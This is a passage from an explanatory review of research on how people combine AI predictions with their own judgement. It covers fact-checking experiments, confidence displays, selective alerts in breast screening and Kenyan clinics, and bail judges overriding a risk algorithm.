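|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see one of three estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
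| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its estimate on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |

For the last two policies, the test figures combine people's results on the statements they received with the AI's expected accuracy on the others. All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people without the AI's estimate. They did better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people.

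When people decided every case, showing them the AI's estimate raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. The best policy let the AI decide when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%. It was 2.6 points more accurate than only showing people the estimate, and 1.6 points more accurate than full automation. Once the AI decided the confident cases, showing its estimate on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. People's accuracy hardly changes across the uncertain range, so telling them whether the AI's estimate is 45% or 60% helps little.

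Leaving out the AI's estimate also saved time. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest alone, they spent about 16 seconds per statement, averaged over all statements. That rose to about 20 seconds when they saw the AI's estimate on the rest, and to about 45 seconds when they decided every statement with its help.

### Beliefs and effort

People may do badly on an AI's confident cases because they overrate their own evidence or underrate the AI's. They may also gather less evidence of their own when the AI seems sure. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated what evidence people had and how they combined it with the AI's estimate:

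1. Take the participants who saw no estimate from the AI and check how often they were right at each level of certainty. If the statements they called 90% likely were true 75% of the time, for example, their evidence was really worth 75%.
2. Measure how the quality of this evidence varies with effort, using the time taken, clicks on the search link and reported use of outside sources.
3. Record the effort of participants who did see the AI's estimate, and use it to work out what evidence they probably had.
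4. Compare their answers with the best possible combination of that evidence and the AI's estimate.
5. Correct one mistake at a time and recalculate their accuracy.

Accuracy would rise by 1.7 percentage points if people relied on their own evidence the right amount, by 0.1 if they responded to the AI correctly, and by 2.2 if they combined everything perfectly. The main problem was therefore that people were overconfident in their own evidence, and they showed hardly any undue distrust of the AI.

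A simple formula describes the same bias. Let *s* be the probability that a person's own evidence supports, *x* the AI's estimate and *p* the person's answer. Then

logit(*p*) = *c* × logit(*s*) + *b* × logit(*x*),

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. If the two sources are independent and true and false statements are equally common, both weights should be 1. The participants' weights were about 1.6 for their own evidence and 0.8 for the AI's estimate. Suppose that a person's evidence supports a 30% chance that a statement is true, and the AI's estimate is 80%. The correct combination is 63%, but the participants' weights give 44%, so they would call the statement false.

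An earlier study of radiologists, which Agarwal and Moehring co-wrote in 2023, found weights of 0.87 and 0.26. In the same example these give 41%, which is also on the wrong side, but this time because the radiologists distrust the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. If so, amateurs need to learn how often their confident judgements are wrong, and professionals need evidence of the AI's accuracy.

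The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and it assumes that all participants combined evidence in the same way. But simpler figures also suggest overconfidence. First-stage participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true.

People put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. This may be partly because those statements were easier, so a better comparison is between people who saw the AI's estimates and people who didn't. Seeing the estimates reduced the measures of effort by 8 to 11% overall. It shortened the time spent per statement by seven seconds when the estimate was above 75%, but by only one second when it was between 25% and 75%.

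This loss of effort barely affected the quality of people's own evidence. The one clear exception was statements the AI rated below 25%, where that evidence supported the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often. Spending less time makes sense for someone who then follows a confident AI, but these participants still overruled it too often.

### The same policy with a stronger AI

GPT-4o is now an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues calculated how GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would change the results. With web access, Sol classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly. Predicted accuracy was lower, at 83.0%, if people saw Sol's estimates and judged every statement themselves.

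The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% with GPT-4o on the same sample. But dividing the work would improve on full automation by only about 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 with GPT-4o, because people would do only slightly better than the model on most of the statements they received.

These figures assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. They probably also understate Sol's accuracy, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked were due to wrong or ambiguous answers in the database. Even the 0.4 points may therefore be too favorable to people.

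### Matching the AI's confidence to the person's

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) explains how an AI's calibrated confidence can mislead even a rational person if it is poorly aligned with their own confidence. Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance of "yes" on two cases whose true chances are 50% and 70%. Its estimates are calibrated on average. But if the person feels surer of "yes" on the 50% case, a rule of trusting "yes" more when both are confident will lead them to trust it more in the case where it is less likely.

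Confidence is aligned when a case on which both the person and the AI are at least as confident in "yes" is also at least as likely to be a "yes". The alignment error is the largest violation of this rule:

max [P(yes | *a*, *h*) − P(yes | *a*′, *h*′)], over all *a* ≤ *a*′ and *h* ≤ *h*′,

where *a* and *a*′ are levels of the AI's confidence in "yes", and *h* and *h*′ are levels of the person's.

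Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this with a card game and 703 people. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card picked at random would be red or black. The player then saw an AI's estimate and could change the guess. The AI's estimates were perfectly calibrated in three of the groups, but the researchers controlled which cards the players saw. In the badly aligned group, players tended to see too few red cards when the pile had more red cards than the AI's estimate implied, and too many when it had fewer.

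When players' first guess was wrong, the two better-aligned groups ended with the right colour 15 to 16 percentage points more often than the badly aligned group. When the first guess was right, the better-aligned groups kept it 1 to 2 points less often. However, the researchers changed the alignment by changing the players' own evidence, which a designer usually can't do.

A fourth group better shows what a designer could achieve. These players saw the same kind of misleading cards as the badly aligned group, but the researchers had used data from 302 other players to calibrate the AI's estimates at each level of human confidence. This reduced the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and improved final guesses by about 2 points. The evidence for an improvement was strong when the first guess was right and weak when it was wrong. Copying the method would require people to record their confidence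 on many past cases.

### Probabilities or explanations

The task also affects whether confidence is the most useful thing to show. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of help on visual puzzles and on reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. They chose questions so that the AI would answer exactly six out of ten correctly.

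On the visual puzzles, people working alone were right 24.6% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time, depending on what else they were shown. The group that also saw a probability for each option scored highest, but no form of extra help was significantly better than showing the answer alone.

The researchers also calculated the score for a rule that used the AI's answer whenever its top answer was more than ten points more probable than the next, and the person's answer otherwise. This rule scored 69.5% on the same 20 people's answers. As in the fact-checking experiment, acting on the AI's confidence seemed to work better than displaying it, although this evidence comes from one small group.

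Confidence was no help on the LSAT questions:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the AI's explanations made people more accurate than the AI itself, ChatGPT-5, which scored 60%. It often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so its probabilities were a poor guide. Its explanations covered every option in a sentence or two, which may have helped people compare the arguments for themselves.

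This result conflicts with the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, whose raters accepted more of the AI's mistakes when they saw its reasoning and verdicts. The results might differ because readers can check the logic of a short argument directly but usually have to look up a fact. However, the two studies also used different models and different kinds of participants, and each LSAT group had only 20 people.

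A separate test with 27 people shows why an organiser shouldn't rely on how confident people feel. After they saw the AI's answers to visual puzzles, explanations raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

### Exaggerated confidence

If people don't respond enough to an AI's confidence, a designer might make the AI look more confident than it is. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* with four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing people's incomes. Participants answered on a sliding scale, saw the advice and could then move their answer. The advice was about 80% accurate and was labelled as an AI's, but it was the average answer of earlier participants.

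The researchers first built a model of how people respond to advice, which predicted whether someone would change their answer and by how much. They then looked for the distortion that would make the predicted final answers most accurate. If *A* is the logit of the original confidence, the display showed

1 / (1 + exp(−sign(*A*)(α|*A*| + β))).

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the confidence unchanged. With invented values of α = 2 and β = 0.5, a confidence of 60% is shown as 79%. The recommended answer never changes. Vodrahalli and colleagues report that exaggerating the AI's confidence improved people's final answers in tests with hundreds of participants.

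The researchers agree with the obvious objection that their AI can mislead its users, and say that the method is not suitable for practical use. Fregosi and colleagues add that in fields such as medicine, false confidence could lead professionals to follow wrong advice without enough thought, though they would still be responsible for the result.

The benefit may not last either. Participants in the exaggeration experiments did not learn the correct answers, so they had little chance to discover that the confidence was inflated. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if people did discover it. In their fact-checking task, a designer who ignored this possibility would show 100% whenever the AI's actual estimate was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was at most 32%, and would expect 74.7% accuracy. Once people had learned what the displayed numbers meant, accuracy would be 73.3%,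 slightly below the 73.5% from showing the AI's actual estimates. Even 74.7% is lower than the 75.1% predicted for openly letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about.

### Coarsened signals

A designer can also simplify the AI's confidence without falsifying it. One policy in the fact-checking experiment replaced the AI's exact estimates with three numbers: 24%, 57% and 81%. Each was the true average for its range, so the signal was less detailed but still calibrated. Accuracy was about the same, at 72.5% with the simplified estimates and 72.3% with the exact ones. A simple traffic-light display might therefore be good enough, although participants saw numbers, not colours.

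Coarsening a prediction can work better than showing it in full detail when people tend to overrule an AI that already has all their information. Bnaya Dreyfuss and Ruru Hoong tested coarsened signals on loan specialists in *Calibrated Coarsening* (2025) and found that a two-level signal, in effect a recommendation, worked better than the full probability. Suppose a specialist overrules any estimate below 70%, and half of the loans the AI favours have a 60% chance of repayment while the other half have a 95% chance. If the display shows the average, about 78%, for every loan in this group, the specialist will follow the AI on the 60% loans too.

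This is an improvement only if the specialist's reasons for overruling the AI add nothing. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if the AI has all of the person's information, letting it decide would be better still. In their experiment, people did have useful information the AI lacked, and coarsening did not significantly improve accuracy. They also calculated that people would agree with the AI most often if shown a two-level signal that split the estimates at just over 50%, even though exact estimates were best for accuracy. A company that judges its display by how often people accept the AI's advice could therefore choose one that makes their decisions less accurate.

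### When to highlight, automate or show nothing

An organiser can compare the options by sorting past cases into bands of AI confidence and measuring accuracy within each band. These are the figures from the fact-checking experiment:

| AI's estimate that a statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | People who see the band's average estimate | People who see no estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
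| Below 40% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| 40% to 68% | at least 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Above 68% | 81% | 79% | 74% |

If only accuracy matters, the AI should decide the top and bottom bands, and people should decide the middle one. The organiser can leave out the AI's estimate in the middle band because it doesn't help there.

If the law or the organisation requires a person to decide, highlighting the AI's confident predictions is the next best option. It would raise accuracy by 12 points in the bottom band and 5 in the top one. This depends on the AI being well calibrated and more accurate than people on those cases. If its confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, as on the LSAT questions, it is better to leave the confidence out and test whether explanations help. If the AI is also less accurate than the person, the organiser should consider not showing its output.

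Automation's advantage over highlighting is small enough that treating a machine's errors as worse than a person's can reverse it. In the bottom band, the AI is wrong on 24% of statements, and people who see its estimate are wrong on 27%. Someone who considers a machine's error 1.2 times as bad as a person's would weigh the AI's error rate as about 29%, and should let people judge these statements with the AI's estimate shown. The same is true of the top band, although the AI might still be the better choice for its most extreme estimates.

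An organiser who already knew the AI's accuracy would need about 1,700 independent human decisions in the bottom band to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap like the one there. With fewer decisions, the choice between highlighting and automating will depend mostly on staff time and on who is accountable for mistakes.

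## Advising only when the person is likely to be wrong

A display that shows the AI's confidence on every case gives people more to read even when they would have decided correctly without it. A more sparing design shows advice only when it is likely to improve the decision, so most cases have none. The person still decides every case. The simulated warning for judges about to release high-risk defendants worked this way, but the simulation could not show how real judges would respond. Researchers have since tried similar designs with online workers, radiologists and primary-care clinicians.

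### What triggers the advice

An organiser can base the trigger on the AI's confidence or on the person's likely error, and the two often pick out different cases. In this invented set of 100 cases, the AI is calibrated:

| Cases | Person right | AI right | Errors removed if the person always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 routine | 98% | 99% | 0.6 |
| 10 in the person's weak area | 50% | 80% | 3.0 |
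| 30 in the AI's weak area | 85% | 70% | −4.5 |

Showing advice whenever the AI is at least 95% confident would interrupt the person 60 times and remove 0.6 errors, whereas showing it only when the person is likely to be wrong would interrupt them 10 times and remove 3. The second approach requires a record of the person's past mistakes and a check that the AI does better than the person on those cases.

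A system can also wait for the person's answer and show advice only if the AI disagrees. The person and the AI would disagree on fewer than two of the 60 routine cases, so even a trigger based on the AI's confidence would then cause few interruptions.

Some designs also account for whether the person is likely to accept advice. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) presents TeamRules, which offers advice only when a model of the person predicts at least a 50% chance that they will accept it. This avoids wasted interruptions, but someone who stubbornly repeats a mistake would get no advice about it.

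### Learning when to advise

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) trained a model to determine when advice would help. They had 1,096 online workers each assess 50 defendants, estimating the risk that each defendant would break the terms of their release. For each case, workers first gave their own estimate. The model then used the case details, the worker's estimate and a risk algorithm's estimate to determine whether to show the worker the algorithm's estimate. Workers who saw it could revise their answer.

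The researchers trained the model on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment, each labelled by whether the algorithm had come closer to the actual outcome. In the new experiment, the model showed the algorithm's estimate 37% of the time. Its decision to show or withhold the estimate was right in 74% of cases.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | How often they adopted it exactly |
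|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | not applicable |
| On randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it was closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 72% |

The score is 1 minus the average squared error. Selected advice worked slightly better than constant advice, but the algorithm alone scored 0.801. The last row is an upper limit, since nobody can know the outcome in advance.

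People with selected advice beat the algorithm by about 0.02 on a second measure, 1 minus the average absolute error, but this measure favours extreme estimates. If a defendant's risk is 30%, an estimate of 0% has the lowest expected error. These participants answered 0% in 11% of their estimates and the algorithm never did, so squared error is the better measure.

People who saw advice less often also followed it more often, which Noti and Chen call the scarcity effect. Better-chosen advice can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in the group that received advice on random cases. Participants in that group who happened to receive less advice adopted it more often (a correlation of −0.23). The researchers suspect that people get used to frequent advice and discount it, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

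Participants who always received the algorithm's estimate also began to judge cases differently before seeing it. They almost stopped answering 0%, although people without advice were more accurate than usual when they gave that answer. Participants who received advice only on selected cases continued to answer 0%. Selective advice may therefore help preserve differences between people's judgement and the algorithm's.

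Selected advice also changed the kinds of error people made. If any estimate above 30% counts as "high risk", people with selected advice wrongly labelled 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42% under constant advice. A court that worried mainly about missed violations might prefer constant advice despite its lower score.

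### Designing advice around people's responses

A recommendation has no effect on someone who would have made the same decision anyway, or who ignores it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, build on this point with a theory in which an algorithm can recommend "yes", recommend "no" or give no recommendation. They assume that a recommendation never pushes anyone in the opposite direction. A person's response to a case then depends only on what they would decide without a recommendation and whether they would comply with one.

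In hiring, for example, the value of recommending "hire" for some kind of applicant is

(chance that the person would otherwise reject the applicant and would comply) × (average benefit of hiring those applicants).

An ordinary predictive algorithm uses the average benefit of hiring all applicants of that kind, including those the person would have hired anyway.

The researchers tested this in a hiring game with 1,083 people, who each judged 25 hypothetical applicants. Participants saw each applicant's role, and the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. A chart showed participants how role and type together determined who was good. All the engineers were good, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Someone who made the best use of either the role or the type alone would be right 76% of the time.

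| Algorithm | Recommends hiring | Recommends rejecting | No recommendation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | all types | 69.5% |
| Predictive | B, C, D, E | A | | 76.2% |
| Triage | D, E | A | B, C | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | D | A, E | B, C | 80.1% |
| Complementary | B, C, D | A, E | | 81.6% |

The predictive algorithm is the most accurate one if nobody overrides it. The complementary algorithm ignores engineers, because participants already know to hire them, and gives the best recommendation for everyone else. The two differ only on type E applicants. The predictive algorithm recommends hiring them because three of the five were good. But two of the good ones were engineers, and only one of the three remaining applicants was good, so the complementary algorithm recommends rejection.

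The published rates imply that the complementary algorithm alone would be right on 18 of the 25 applicants, one fewer than the predictive algorithm. People still did better with the complementary algorithm's advice, because they often overrode it for engineers. An organiser who chose the algorithm that was more accurate on its own would therefore have chosen the worse adviser.

The most successful algorithm gave a recommendation on every applicant, so the experiment supports fitting advice to the person more than it supports withholding advice. That algorithm's lead over complementary triage could be due to chance. In theory, complementary triage should have done much better, since a perfectly rational person using it would make only one mistake in 25. But when real participants had no recommendation, they tended to hire from each group about as often as its members were good, when they should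 have hired all the sales applicants and none from communications. Withholding advice leads to mistakes when the person has useful information but applies it inconsistently.

### Learning from a person's mistakes

In the hiring game, the researchers knew how role and type determined ability, but a real organiser may have only a record of unaided decisions and their outcomes. McLaughlin and Spiess propose using that record to find the kinds of case in which the person's "yes" or "no" is often wrong, and recommending the opposite in those cases.

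How often is often enough depends on how selectively people comply. Suppose that both kinds of error are equally bad and that a person is κ times as likely to accept a recommendation when their own decision is wrong as when it is right. If their decision is wrong in a share *m* of cases, recommending the opposite helps when

*m* > 1/(1 + κ).

If people comply without any sense of when they are wrong, κ is 1 and the system should advise only where they are wrong more than half the time. This threshold falls to 25% if κ is 3 and rises to 75% if κ is one third.

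A designer can't learn κ from a record of unaided decisions. In the hiring data, the rule produces the successful complementary algorithm only if the designer assumes κ is roughly 4 or more. At κ = 1, the resulting algorithm recommends hiring types B to E and gives no recommendation on type A.

The researchers also describe a method that uses randomised trials of several algorithms. For each kind of case, it copies the recommendation from whichever algorithm led to the most correct decisions. In their own experiment, the method reproduces the triage algorithm, which scored 78.8%, below the complementary algorithm's 81.6%. The method assumes that people respond to a recommendation in the same way regardless of what the algorithm does in other cases, and the lower score suggests that they don't. Organisers should test a complete advising rule before they rely on it.

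### Breast screening in Germany and Sweden

The clearest field example of advice after disagreement comes from PRAIM, an observational study of 461,818 women in German breast screening, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). Two radiologists read each scan independently. Those who used the AI software saw a "normal" tag on the scans it rated least suspicious. The software also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these scans normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

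Among 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with the software, the safety net produced 2,233 alerts, fewer than one per 100 scans. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 of the women they concerned had breast cancer, which is one cancer for every 11 alerts produced. Eisemann and colleagues state that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader might have caught some.

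After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Without adjustment, the rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. With the software, they also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests.

The adjustment was needed because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some read the "normal" scans with it and then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The result held up in several checks, but it depends on the adjustment removing this bias. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

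More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never spread. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. The researchers left it to a follow-up after two to three years to determine how many of the extra cancers would have become dangerous and how many of the rejected alerts were right.

Randomised evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial with a different design. The AI gave every scan a risk score. Low- and intermediate-risk scans then went to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

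*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a trial of about 106,000 women. The trial counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with standard double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not materially worse, but did not prove that it prevented interval cancers.

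Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 44.2% reduction in reading work.

MASAI followed women long enough to count the cancers that screening missed, which PRAIM did not. But it tested the risk scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Neither study compared a safety net with showing the same AI's output on every scan.

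### Error alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check clinicians' work during a visit. The tool, AI Consult, runs in the background each time a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medication. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing. It alerts the clinician when the model judges an entry to be wrong, and does not use any record of that clinician's past errors.

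*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Of the patients reached in follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together, and OpenAI's GPT-4o model powered the tool.

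*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult, and analysed 9,347 patients enrolled between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics, which may be why the group with the tool did slightly worse in the raw figures but better in the adjusted ones.

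The trial therefore did not show that patients were better off. Michigan Public (2026) reports that treatment failure is so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people.

Expert reviewers rated clinicians' work more highly when the clinicians used AI Consult. The odds that a record contained an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 70% higher. But reviewers in both studies judged written records, which AI Consult prompts clinicians to complete, so part of the improvement may be in what clinicians wrote down rather than in the care they gave.

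People can still reject good advice that comes at the right moment. The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought the clinician's decision whether to follow it was justified in only 28%.

### What happens when the AI gives no advice

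Simulations of selective advice usually assume that people who receive no advice will decide as if the AI did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 US clinicians in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. Each clinician judged nine cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. For each case, they decided whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each a cause, and which treatments to give.

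The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, half of the clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. The rest saw only the more reliable ones, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the others. The researchers had picked out 28 predictions on which the AI was right only about 10% of the time. These are the results for those 28:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
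|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Withholding the bad predictions restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy, but clinicians made different mistakes. They diagnosed fewer conditions that weren't there but missed more real ones. The increase in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, could be due to chance. Missed treatments showed a statistically significant rise of 35% compared with no AI.

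Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was unlikely, although they had to pass a test question about its meaning before continuing. The conditions that still had a prediction may also have drawn their attention away from the one that didn't. Clinicians also rated these cases as slightly harder, and Jabbour and colleagues suggest that slower, more deliberate thinking can lead to diagnostic errors.

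The study probably makes withholding look easier than it is. The researchers knew which predictions were bad, whereas a real system would have to estimate this and would miss some confident errors. Clinicians also always judged the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences.

The wording of the message also matters. In 2022, Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues studied people who looked for animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. Withholding the AI's prediction reduced the harm from inaccurate AI, and people became more accurate when a message said that the AI had deferred but did not reveal its prediction. Each photograph involved a single yes-or-no question, so there were no other predictions to distract people. A message that helps in that task could still mislead a doctor who sees predictions for two conditions and none for a third.

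A blank screen can mean that the AI found no problem, was too unsure to advise or failed to run. An organiser should make these cases look different. Penda's green tick shows that the check has run, while the message "the model defers to you" shows that the person can't rely on the AI for that decision.

### Alert fatigue, late alerts and false reassurance

Alert fatigue sets in when people see so many unhelpful alerts that they begin to ignore all of them. Penda ran into this problem while testing AI Consult, which raised too many red alerts for details missing from the patient's history. Acting on all of them would have required too big a change in how the clinics recorded histories, so the team made the threshold more lenient. Acknowledging one red alert could also lead to another, because it triggered a new check of the unfinished notes.

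Even after these changes, red alerts appeared in 45% of visits at the start of the study and 35% by the end. Korom and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid the errors. But that is still a lot of interruptions, and the scarcity effect suggests that people would take alerts more seriously if they were rarer.

A high rejection rate alone doesn't prove fatigue. German radiologists rejected just over half of the safety net's alerts, and many of those rejections may have been correct. A rising rejection rate for alerts that later prove right is a better sign, but an organiser can detect it only by following up rejected alerts.

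Alerts can also come too late. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to change them. The team moved the check earlier and chose a fast model over slower reasoning models. Waiting for the person's answer therefore works best when that answer is still private, as it is for a radiologist who has not yet submitted a report.

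False reassurance is harder to see because it happens on cases without an alert. People who trust the AI to catch their mistakes may check less carefully. If alerts lead people to correct a share *s* of their errors, the benefit disappears once carelessness multiplies their original errors by 1/(1 − *s*). Errors would have to double to cancel the benefit of correcting half of them, but a rise of about 11% would cancel the benefit of correcting 10%.

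The German study is weak evidence of this effect. Radiologists using the software found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged "normal" (0.13 per 1,000), while those in the comparison group found 25 among 107,164 scans that the AI also rated normal (0.23 per 1,000). The tag may have made radiologists less alert to cancer in those scans. But the numbers are small, the groups were not randomly assigned, and some radiologists in the comparison group may have seen the tags in their worklists. To measure false reassurance properly, an organiser would need independent experts to regularly recheck a random sample of the cases on which the AI raised no alert.

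## Letting people override the machine

Once a rule assigns some cases to an AI, the rule's designer must decide whether a person may still override the AI's answers. Overrides let people use information the AI lacks, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example, but they also bring back the human errors that deferring was meant to avoid. The most detailed evidence on which effect is larger comes from courts, where judges are usually free to reject an algorithm's recommendation.

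### Bail judges with a recommendation

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points system scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, using facts such as age and criminal record. It recommended jail for the riskiest 16% and release for everyone else.

The judges could override the machine for any reason. They jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended jailing. Overall, they overrode it in 18% of cases. But its recommendations did influence them. Release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to jail.

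Judges also saw a written report containing facts that the algorithm didn't use, including the details of the charge, the defendant's address, and any warning about mental illness or danger to a witness. They usually decided from this report, before a video hearing of less than five minutes. Most of the information that only the judges had was therefore on paper, and the city could have given some of it to the algorithm.

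### Scoring overrides when outcomes are missing

A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may disagree about the risk, or may think jail is more harmful than the algorithm's designers did. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. They compared a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, with a policy of releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If the judge differed from the designers only in strictness, the defendants released under each approach should have the same rate of misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests, whereas the rates will differ if the judge ranked defendants differently.

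The selective labels problem remains, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge jailed. Contraction can't evaluate such releases, so Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes, relying on the nearly random assignment of judges to cases:

1. Take all defendants with scores at or below some cut-off. For each judge, record the share released and the misconduct rate among them.
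2. Draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the cut-off went free, which is what the algorithm would recommend.
3. Repeat this for other cut-offs, to cover the range of judges' release rates.
4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, allowing for chance.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 points. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher, or about 300 extra incidents a year.

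The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This estimate is less certain. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, and the line predicts 14.7% if everyone had gone free. Since judges released 83% of defendants, that prediction implies that only about 9% of those they jailed would have missed court or been arrested. That is surprisingly low for people who looked riskier on paper, and raising the 14.7% by one point would raise the 9% by about six points.

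The comparison with the algorithm depends less on extending the line, because at most of the lower scores at least one judge released everyone. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and used worst-case limits for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

Other motives don't explain much of the result either. The result was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and education levels. But the method scores all of a judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking together, so a judge who did worse overall may still have made some good overrides.

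### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, gender, political party and legal training did not predict which judges would do well, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

That group consisted of judges whose estimated chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of them may not have beaten it. Misconduct for the group as a whole was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, compared with 3.5 points above it for the other judges.

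To find out why, Angelova and colleagues built models of the judges' habits, like the predicted judge in the bail study. The better judges outperformed the models of their own habits, while the other judges did worse than theirs. Both groups used the algorithm's inputs similarly, which suggests that they differed in how they used other information.

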